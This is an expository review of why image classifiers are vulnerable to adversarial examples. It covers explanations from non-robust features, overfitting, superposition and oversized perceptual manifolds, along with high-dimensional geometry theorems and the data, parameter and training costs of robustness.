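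All the networks in these experiments are old and none had adversarial training. The experiments show what happens when directions are removed from an existing network, but not that a differently trained network must depend on the same directions in the same way. Attacks needed the smallest changes when confined to the sets of directions that preserved the object's recognisable appearance, so the useful information there was at least partly visible to people. Jetley and colleagues blame the network's crude response, which is roughly to add up how much of each pattern is present, rather than the directions themselves. On that view, brittleness comes with the capability of present networks, but a network that combined the same information more intelligently might avoid it.

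### Some adversarial examples are plain errors

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), another of the *Distill* replies, shows that useful patterns are not the only source of adversarial examples. If they were, every successful attack should transfer to other networks, and networks should be able to learn something about the categories from it. Nakkiran built attacks that meet neither condition. He trained a target network and ten more of the same design from different random starting weights. At each step, his attack pushes the target network towards a wrong category and the ten others towards the correct one. The resulting change fools the target network through that network's own peculiarities.

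He compared it with ordinary PGD and then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both. The last two columns show how often a network trained on the altered images gave real photographs the true label or the shifted one.

| Attack | Fools the target network | Also fools a fresh network | True label after training | Shifted label after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
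| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nearly every photograph has an error of this kind close by, at least for the network he attacked. A network that no longer used the useful faint patterns would therefore still not be robust if these errors remained. The PGD rows also show that the original result varies with the attack. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the new network followed the visible shapes more often than the faint patterns, the reverse of what Ilyas and colleagues found with their small ℓ2 budget.

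The experiment has a weakness too. The attack pushes ten networks towards the correct category, so it probably strengthens that category's faint patterns. This would help explain why the new network learned the shifted labels so well, so the test doesn't prove that the perturbations contain no useful features. The experiment does show that the target network responds to something the other networks ignore.

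Nakkiran added a toy problem where brittleness brings no benefit. A network must tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight noise in the pixels and the wrong label on 10% of the images. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the training data, and it became brittle only as it adjusted its decision boundary to fit the mislabelled images.

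Engstrom and colleagues accepted the finding but said they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that fixing errors won't remove the problem while useful non-robust features exist. They also noted that Nakkiran's images fit their earlier trend, since models also fail to learn from attacks that don't transfer. So some adversarial examples evidently come from useful features and others don't, and only the first kind could be a necessary result of accuracy. Errors from overfitting are a defect that better labels, more data or earlier stopping should reduce.

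### Packing too many features into a layer

Another account is that networks fail because of how they store what they have learned. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) explains that a layer with n numbers can hold only n features without overlap. If each feature is absent from most images, the layer can hold many more by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition. Because of the overlap, one feature's presence also registers weakly as others. On ordinary inputs few features are present at once, and the network can learn to ignore small false signals.

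An attacker can make the false signals add up. Elhage and colleagues showed this in 2022 in small artificial networks. If an attacker raises each of m interfering features by a small amount δᵢ, and feature i overlaps with the target feature by cᵢ, the target's false signal is

$$\delta_1 c_1 + \delta_2 c_2 + \dots + \delta_m c_m$$

Suppose 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1 and the attacker raises each by 0.1. Each feature then adds 0.01 to the target, for a total of 0.5. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear classifier, but here it applies to a layer's stored features as well as to pixels, and the attacker can repeat it in successive layers.

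Gorton and Lewis tested the idea in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them, where the number of features stored per dimension can be counted. They trained 30 networks, varying how often each feature appeared, from always to one time in ten. When features were rarer, the networks packed more of them into each dimension, and networks with more packing were more vulnerable to a perturbation of 10% of the usual input size. Vulnerability dipped, however, where networks stored features in opposite pairs along the same axis.

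Changing how often features appear also changes the data, which makes the comparison less clean, so they also intervened in the other direction. Adversarial training on the same data reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one pair of networks they examined closely, the average overlap was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some robust networks were more robust than their number of features per dimension would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter too.

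In real networks, researchers can vary robustness and measure superposition, but they can't test the reverse because nobody has a method for changing superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis studied existing ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet against attacks with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The autoencoders rebuilt the activity of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. They also found that attacked images activate more dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, a clean image activated about 126 entries, an image attacked with PGD about 351, and an image attacked with a weaker single-step method only 128.

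The reconstruction result might instead occur because robust networks use fewer features, which would make them easier to reconstruct however they pack those features. The attack result fits interference well, but a strong attack might activate many features for other reasons.

Gorton and Lewis say that if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples, the trade-off is fundamental and unavoidable, because superposition lets a small network act like a much larger one. On this account, brittleness is a product of capability only when the network's size is fixed. A layer with enough dimensions could give every feature its own direction, but the network would be larger and need more computation. It might be impractically large, since nobody knows how many features a good classifier needs. The account fits the finding by Mądry and colleagues that robust networks need more capacity.

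### Categories that include too much

Salvatore and colleagues attribute these failures to the size of a network's perceptual manifolds. The manifold for a category is the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that category with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network's confidence passes that threshold. With an ordinary network, the resulting images still look like noise to a person, even though the network confidently classifies them as, for example, cats.

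They then estimate how many dimensions this set extends in. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variance λ of the samples along each of the D main directions in which they vary:

$$d = \frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_D)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots + \lambda_D^2}$$

d is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and D if it is equal in all directions. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, d is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of one category, it is about 10. A different estimate, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gives at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photographs.

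The same thing happens in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. At its full input size, its manifolds have more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions. The manifold for a string of random letters has as many dimensions as the one for "a photo of a bedroom".

A random image tends to lie close to a set that extends in nearly every dimension. Salvatore and colleagues quantify this by modelling the manifold as an ellipsoid placed at random among the possible images. Each dimension in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6 on average to its squared distance from a random image, because that is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. If the ellipsoid extends in only 20 of the 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as between two random images. If it extends in all 3,072 and has a realistic volume, the squared distance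 falls to about 50.

This is much closer, but still too far to explain real attacks, because changing every number by 8/255 gives a squared distance of only about 3. The toy calculation shows why high-dimensional categories lie close together, but not why such tiny changes are enough for an attacker. Measurements on real networks come closer to explaining this. Across a range of models, the squared distance from random noise to the manifold fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional manifolds towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter.

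Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional manifolds. Even the most robust had an average participation ratio of about 250, compared with 10 for photographs. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, a few samples from the smallest manifolds were recognisable as a horse, dog or deer. Those manifolds had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. The pattern is more convincing because no one had trained these networks to shrink their manifolds.

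This is still only a correlation, though, and the 90% threshold may exaggerate it. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about test photographs that they label correctly, while ordinary ones are often at least 95% confident. The same threshold therefore selects a more extreme set of images for a robust network, which alone could make its manifold look smaller.

High dimension isn't enough to make a classifier brittle either. A classifier that told plain white squares from plain black ones by their average brightness would call any sufficiently bright jumble of pixels "white", so its manifold for "white" would extend in every dimension. An attacker would still have to change a black square drastically to fool it. Sorting photographs into ten categories is much harder, but the example shows that the manifold's position matters as well as its dimension.

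On this account brittleness is a defect, because being certain that noise is a cat doesn't help a network classify real photographs. Salvatore and colleagues stress that training could lower the dimension of a manifold, and they expect that networks won't become fully robust until it does. They also regard the non-robust features account as a concession, because it accepts that machines see differently from people. But the two accounts may be closer than that suggests, since reliance on faint patterns could itself produce an enormous manifold. If a faint pattern is enough to make a network answer "cat", noise that contains the pattern will get the same answer.

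### How to tell the accounts apart

Adversarial training is a poor way to choose between these explanations because it changes several things at once. It makes networks less dependent on faint patterns, appears to reduce superposition, and is associated with smaller manifolds. A better experiment would change only one of these.

The obvious way to test whether superposition causes brittleness is to give a network much more room while holding the number of features it represents roughly constant. If brittleness falls and clean accuracy stays the same, packing was a large part of the problem, and reducing it requires a larger network. Just widening an ordinary network would be a weaker test, because the network might fill the extra space with more features and pack them just as tightly.

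One could test the manifold account by training networks to give low confidence to unrecognisable images, without showing them any attacked photographs. If the account is right, robustness to small perturbations should rise as the manifolds shrink, and clean accuracy should not fall. If the manifolds shrank but the networks stayed as brittle as before, the manifolds' high dimension would look more like a symptom of brittleness than a cause.

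If overfitting causes brittleness, networks should become less brittle as training sets grow and their labels improve, even under ordinary training. Brittleness that comes from useful faint patterns should persist, because those patterns are real regularities in photographs. Removing them should reduce accuracy mainly on photographs where the visible evidence is ambiguous, such as a blurred animal that might be a cat or a dog. If robust networks lose accuracy evenly across easy and hard photographs, a shortage of capacity or data is a more likely cause of the loss.

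## Can it be proved that no accurate classifier is robust?

The explanations so far concern how particular networks go wrong, and most of them leave open the possibility that a better network would not. Several theorems about high-dimensional geometry imply that, under certain conditions, almost every input lies close to an error, whatever the classifier's design. If photographs meet those conditions, no image classifier can avoid being brittle.

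### Almost everything lies near the edge

On an ordinary globe, a cap around the north pole that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to a latitude of about 78 degrees, and most places are far from it. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, a cap that covers 1% of the surface reaches down to about 6 degrees, almost to the equator. This is because the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1 on a sphere of radius 1, so with 500 coordinates, each is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so most of the surface is close to the equator, with 98% of it within 6 degrees.

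A typical point is therefore only about 0.10 away from the cap, and 99% of points are within 0.21 of it, although two random points are usually about 1.41 apart. Moving or reshaping the cap wouldn't put it farther from the other points, because by the isoperimetric inequality, a cap is already as far from them as a region with its share of the surface can be. In high dimensions, nearly every point lies close to any region that isn't tiny, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure. If the region is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, almost every input can be close to an error even when the error rate is low.

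Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, built a task where this reasoning applies exactly. The inputs are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with a version of PGD that moves a point only along its own sphere, so the correct answer never changes. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

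For any classifier that gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, they prove that the average distance d to the nearest error is at most about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations (2.33 for 99%). In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% allows an average distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in ten million allows 0.23. To double the distance from 0.10, a designer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, and all of them came close to this limit. Their errors were about as far from typical points as errors of that total size can be.

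The theorem doesn't rule out a robust classifier, because a classifier with no errors has no nearby errors either. A rule that classifies points by whether they are more than 1.15 from the centre is always right. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network that can represent such a rule, and with unlimited training data it learned a perfect one. Trained on only a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of the 500 numbers that define its boundary were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs. The mistakes in these numbers cancel out on a typical point, but an attacker can find a point where they add up. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method, which uses the distances between points to build a nearly perfect robust classifier for the two spheres from a modest amount of data.

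### From random noise to adversarial errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the same geometry to real images by adding the high-dimensional spread themselves. They take one image and add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Suppose that the classifier's boundary is flat near the image and that the classifier misjudges a share μ of the noisy copies. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is then

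$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a noisy copy across it, and that component has a standard deviation of σ however many pixels there are. If 1% of the copies cross, the boundary must be 2.33σ away. The noise has a component of size σ in every dimension, so its total length is about σ√n, where n is the number of dimensions. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a typical noisy copy lies about 388σ from the original, about 167 times as far away as the nearest error. For CIFAR-10 images and σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 and a typical noisy copy at 5.54.

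On this account, a flat decision boundary is enough to explain adversarial examples. If a small share of very noisy copies of an image cross such a boundary, the boundary is already close to the image. Ford and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks by comparing the noise level at which 1% of copies failed with the distance to the closest error that PGD found. Most test images were near the line expected for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than a flat boundary would put them.

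Real boundaries are not exactly flat. For a boundary of any shape, the isoperimetric inequality proves that at least half of the noisy copies have an error within −σΦ⁻¹(μ). It guarantees nothing about the original image, because a classifier could be right everywhere within some distance of the original and make all its mistakes further out. Ford and colleagues found such a case in the handwritten-digit network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. The training made the network resist small attacks but did not improve its performance on noisy digits.

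Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, started from the opposite observation, that networks open to tiny attacks often withstand much larger random changes. In their simplest model, each category fills a ball of radius 1, and the two centres are a short distance apart. With 10,000 dimensions and centres 0.1 apart, their formulas give these results for a flat boundary halfway between the centres:

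- It classifies at least 99.9998% of points correctly.
- At least 99.9998% of points have an error within a distance of 0.1.
- A random change of up to the same size causes an error at most about three times in 100,000.

The balls overlap almost completely, but because of concentration of measure, nearly all the volume of each ball lies in a thin slice through its centre. The attacker only has to move a point from one slice to the other. The attacked input then looks like a typical member of the other category, as in the model of Tsipras and colleagues, so the vulnerability comes from how close the categories are.

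Sutton and colleagues also trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 categories apart. In the median pair, the network classified 95.8% of test images correctly and an attack succeeded on 90%. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each vulnerable image. When the changes were up to five times as large as the successful attack, at least one of the 2,000 caused an error on 2.6% of these images. When they were up to ten times as large, at least one did so on 41%, whereas the formula for a perfectly flat boundary predicts about one image in 5,000. Either the boundaries are bent or the attack missed closer errors, so the flat model explains the general pattern better than the exact numbers.

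### Do images fill enough of the space?

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a limit that covers every classifier, even the best possible one. They treat an image with n values between 0 and 1 as a point in an n-dimensional cube. The number U measures how tightly a category's images cluster. It is 1 if they spread evenly over the whole cube, and it grows as they crowd into a smaller part. Take any category to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. For a random image from that category, the probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or has an error within an ℓ2 distance of ε is at least

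$$1 - U\left[1 - \Phi\left(\sqrt{2\pi}\;\varepsilon\right)\right]$$

With U = 1 and the standard CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this comes to 89%. But U = 1 describes images spread evenly over the cube, which are random static. If a category's images instead used only half the range of each of their 3,072 values, which still allows far more variety than photographs of cats have, U would be 2³⁰⁷². The formula would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two images of static.

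The guarantee is weaker still for the ℓ∞ norm, because the formula inside the cube stays the same while the useful perturbation budgets are much smaller. At 8/255, it is 53% even with U = 1, compared with 50% for no attack. Shafahi and colleagues show that some regions of the cube do grow about this slowly, so the weak guarantee isn't a flaw in their proof.

Shafahi and colleagues also argue that the number of dimensions does not itself determine how robust a classifier can be. They enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness unchanged if the budget grows in step with the size of the image. Tanay and Griffin had found the same for linear classifiers. CIFAR-10 photographs have almost exactly as many values as digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,072 and 3,136), yet networks were far more vulnerable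 on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that photographs are more complex, so they cluster less tightly and the limit on robustness is lower. This is plausible, but the comparison can't distinguish a lower limit from a harder learning problem. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the limit depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm, and nobody knows the exact distribution of real images.

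*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) makes a stronger claim using isoperimetric bounds of this type, and also considers how they apply to human vision. A limit that holds for both people and machines can't explain why machines fail on altered photographs that people recognise easily.

Real images are not evenly spread, which matters a great deal for these results. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a way to misclassify 1% of handwritten digits while keeping the errors as far as possible from the digits on average. They did this by cutting off a region along the direction in which the digits vary most. The average ℓ2 distance from a digit to that region was 6.59, whereas an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. They also cut off a region along a direction in which digits hardly vary. It contained only 0.01%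 of the digits, but its average distance was just 0.084. For digits, then, the error rate is a poor guide to how near the errors are, and ordinary networks could become much more robust without becoming more accurate.

If the photographs of one category vary in only about 20 dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimated, concentration is much weaker. On a sphere of radius 1 in 20 dimensions, the average distance from a point on the surface to a region covering 1% of it can be as large as about 0.5, compared with 0.10 in 500 dimensions.

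Kindermans and Staats's experiment in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) also suggests that most adversarial examples have another source. They used an artificial visual task in which they knew the correct boundary and could approximate training on unlimited data. Ordinary test errors occurred close to that boundary, on images that people also found hard, while adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to images that the task could actually produce reduced adversarial errors by 90%, and most of the remaining errors were close to the correct boundary. Concentration among the task's own images could explain at most those remaining errors. Zhao similarly treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

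### How far apart are the categories?

The results on spheres and noise apply only to classifiers that make errors. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes such limits from those that follow from the problem alone, which apply even to a perfect classifier. The problem alone rules out robustness only if an attacker can turn images of different categories into the same image, or nearly the same one.

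An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most ε can make two images identical only if they are at most 2ε apart in ℓ∞ distance. To check whether this could happen to images with different labels, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between such images in four standard image collections in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*.

| Collection | Usual ℓ∞ budget | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image with a different label |
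|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance is more than twice the budget. Yang and colleagues got these figures after leaving out a handful of SVHN and Restricted ImageNet images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels.

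They then prove that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever categories are at least 2r apart. For an image x, the classifier computes one score per category:

$$f_i(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to the nearest image in category } i}{r}$$

The classifier picks the category with the lowest score. An image of a cat has a score of 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other category. If an attacker changes the image by less than r, each score changes by less than 1, so "cat" stays below 1 and the others stay above 1. The classifier is right on every image and withstands every such attack. The proof works because the function is locally smooth, meaning its scores can't change faster than a fixed rate near the data. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between images of different categories is 0.212, so r = 0.106, more than three times the usual limit on an attacker's changes.

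This construction needs a complete list of the images in each category, which nobody has. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements on samples don't prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible for the full range of images. They argue that if images from different categories do come close together, this happens too rarely to show up in the test sets. They also trained networks of standard designs on data that included the test images, and the CIFAR-10 network had 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. So an ordinary network can represent such a classifier, though this doesn't show that it can learn one without the test images.

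A further problem is that sampled images are usually far apart whatever their labels mean. When Yang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images was 0.125, still twice what the budget requires. The average distance barely changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. With so few images in so large a space, almost any two differ greatly in at least one pixel.

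The model of Tsipras and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. Among 50,000 inputs drawn from it, each with 10,000 faint features, any two with different labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature. That is about 70 times the attacker's budget of 0.06, yet their theorem proves that no classifier for this data can be both robust and highly accurate. Yang and colleagues reply that the model's two categories overlap, because normal distributions extend without limit, and that real image categories don't. They may well be right, but the measured distances can't establish that real categories don't overlap.

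The better reason to think that a robust and accurate classifier exists is that changes within the standard budgets shouldn't change an image's true label. The distances in the table support this, since they show that the collections contain no pairs of images that contradict it. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness isn't intrinsic to image classification. That is probably correct for the usual benchmarks and budgets, except perhaps for the few photographs whose category is unclear even to people.

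### How near must the remaining errors be?

A classifier's error rate on noisy copies of photographs limits how far away the nearest error can be, because the noise spreads in every dimension, however few dimensions the photographs occupy. The bound that Ford and colleagues used therefore holds for every classifier and needs no assumption about photographs. An error rate on unaltered photographs sets no such limit, as the digits showed. The table gives the greatest possible distance from the median noisy copy to the nearest error.

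| Share of noisy copies misjudged | Greatest distance in units of σ | Distance when σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.13 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 0.31 |
| One in a million | 4.75 | 0.48 |

The noise shifts a typical pixel value by about 25 steps out of 255, which is easy to see but usually leaves the object recognisable. To be robust at the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on at least half of the copies with this much noise, a classifier can misclassify at most about three copies in ten million. An error within a given ℓ2 distance might still fall outside an ℓ∞ budget such as 8/255, because the harmful change might be concentrated in a few pixels.

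Present networks are far from such error rates. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with added noise, and at σ = 0.15 it correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The geometry permits a classifier that makes no errors on noisy copies, and the bound would not constrain it. The large gap between training and test accuracy suggests that the obstacle is learning, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise places the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise well to new images.

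## What does robustness cost in data, model size and computation?

A learner may fail to find a robust classifier because it has too few examples, too few parameters or too little computing time. For each of these resources, theorists have found settings where an accurate and robust classifier exists, but a learner with only enough of that resource for clean accuracy can't find it. Robustness takes only a few times more of the resource than ordinary learning in some of these settings, and astronomically more in others.

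### Examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied two categories that form round clouds of points in d dimensions, one centred on a point θ and the other on −θ. Each of the d features carries a signal of about 1, positive or negative, hidden in random noise. The learner has to estimate θ from labelled examples. If the standard deviation of the noise is at most a small multiple of d to the power ¼, a single example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. At the noisy end of that range, the number of examples needed to withstand an ℓ∞ budget of ε lies between

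$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where c and c′ are constants. For a fixed ε, robustness therefore takes about √d times as many examples.

The upper figure holds for budgets of up to a quarter of the signal, so the attacker can't reverse the signal, unlike in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. Suppose there are 3,072 features, each with a signal of 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 4.75, and the attacker's budget is 0.25. Someone who knew θ would make almost no errors, even under attack. A learner that estimates θ from one example has a clean accuracy of about 99% but a robust accuracy of about 53%, little better than guessing. Averaging five examples raises its robust accuracy to about 99.5%.

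The estimate from one example is mostly noise, since each weight is off by about 4.75 when its true value is 1 or −1. These errors largely cancel on an ordinary input, but an attacker can exploit the wrong weights as easily as the right ones. The gap here is only fivefold, but it grows with the square root of the number of features, and that square root is about seven times larger for an ImageNet picture.

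The lower limit applies to every algorithm. From the same examples, an attacker can compute the best available estimate of θ and shift every input by that amount towards the midpoint between the categories. The two categories then look alike to any learner that has seen only those examples. When examples are few, the best estimate is close to zero, so the shift stays within the attack budget. One shift per category fools every learner, so this model also reproduces the transfer of attacks between networks. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), later work extended the √d gap to other norms with a tight bound.

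The gap depends on the kind of data, though. In a second model, every feature is exactly +1 or −1 and matches its category's pattern only slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for 99% clean accuracy, and linear classifiers need about √d times as many examples to be robust. But rounding each attacked value to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs only one example to be as accurate under attack as on clean inputs.

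Handwritten digits resemble this second model because most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. When Schmidt and colleagues put a fixed rounding layer at the front of a digit classifier, the classifier needed far fewer training examples to become robust. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

Their other experiments fit the theory. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network resisted attacks on every training image, but its robust accuracy on test photographs was only 47%, compared with a clean accuracy of about 87%. On a collection of more than 600,000 house numbers, clean accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did. These results show that robust learning needs more data on real images too, but not that the amount needed follows the √d formula.

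Many of the extra examples may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split a classifier's robust error into its ordinary error and its instability (how often an attacker can change its answer, right or wrong). Measuring or reducing instability doesn't require labels. They prove that with enough unlabelled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

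### Why correct extra examples can lower accuracy

A shortage of data explains why robust accuracy is low, but not why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. That drop is odd, because attacked images with correct labels are additional correct information. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how it can happen even when the best classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

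In one study, a learner predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. The labels contain no noise, and the learner has fewer examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the examples. It picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only example is the input (0, 0, 1), whose label is 1. The smallest weights that fit are (0, 0, 1), so only the first one is wrong. Now add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are ½ each. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further from it.

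Which change matters more depends on how much each feature varies in the data. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 9, the extra example raises the average squared error from 1 to 2.5. The attacked copies in adversarial training can have the same effect. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that error can't increase in this way if all features vary equally, or if the examples together cover every direction. The increase therefore comes from limited data combined with the learner's rule for choosing among solutions.

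Their remedy is robust self-training, which earlier researchers had proposed to improve robustness. It trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses that model to label many unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on both. The unlabelled inputs show which features vary most, so the robust model learns to stay closest to the ordinary one on those features. In the example, the method chooses, from all the weights that fit both inputs, those whose predictions differ least from the ordinary model's. The first two weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the error falls to 0.1, below the original 1.

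They prove that, for this kind of regression and with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never gives a higher clean error than the ordinary model it starts from. The resulting model's robust error equals its clean error, and robust error cannot be lower than that. They then tested the method on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 500,000 additional unlabelled photographs.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
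|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled photographs | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training, with the same photographs | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The unlabelled photographs raised the robust model's accuracy on both clean and attacked images, although a stronger attack than PGD would probably lower the figures for attacked images. They also improved ordinary training, so the fair comparison is between models trained on the same data. The robust model's clean accuracy was 7.9 points below the ordinary model's without the extra photographs and 4.6 points below with them, so the gap shrank by about 40%. In the theorem the gap disappears, but the theorem assumes an unlimited supply of unlabelled data, not half a million images, and photographs and deep networks don't meet its other conditions.

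Whether training for robustness lowers clean accuracy also depends on the attack. When the attacker could rotate photographs by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their width, adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust self-training raised it to 95.8%.

### Parameters

Suppose a network scores images in one category near +1 and images in the other near −1. Its Lipschitz constant L is the most the score can change, between any two images, per unit of ℓ2 distance between them. A score of 1 can't reach 0 unless the image changes by at least 1/L, so a small L guarantees robustness.

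Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower limit on L for any model with p parameters that closely fits n noisy examples in d dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, and on a scale where a typical input has a length of about 1, it is

$$L \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels are partly random, and the model fits the training examples more closely than this noise should allow, which means that it has memorised some of the noise.
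- The inputs show the concentration of measure described earlier for high-dimensional spheres, or come from a mixture of clouds that each do.
- The weights are not astronomically large.

The proof relies on concentration, which makes a function with a small L give nearly the same score to almost every input. The chance that any one such function matches n random labels is therefore tiny, at most about e to the power −nd/L². A model with p parameters can represent roughly e to the power p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which is the formula rearranged.

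The limit is essentially the best possible. A model can store every training input with its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump in the score around each one. This fits the data with an L of about 1, so memorising the labels smoothly takes about as many numbers as storing the data.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs with 3,072 values each, so a smooth fit needs about 154 million parameters. Fitting the labels without regard to smoothness should take only about 50,000. The formula gives an L of about 55 with 50,000 parameters and about 3 with 15 million.

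These numbers are a rough guide at best. The formula omits constants, uses the ℓ2 norm instead of ℓ∞, and describes the fit to training data instead of accuracy on new images. It's also unclear how much noise photograph labels contain. The biggest uncertainty is d, because photographs don't vary freely in all 3,072 dimensions. Using Salvatore and colleagues' estimate of about 20 dimensions per category reduces the 154 million parameters to one million.

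Bubeck and Sellke also apply their formula to handwritten digits, in a comparison they call highly speculative. Assuming 15 to 150 effective dimensions, they estimate that a model needs roughly one to ten million parameters to fit 60,000 images robustly. When Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained digit classifiers of different sizes, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The formula is much closer to these results than the old rule of one parameter per example, but the jump came well below the predicted range.

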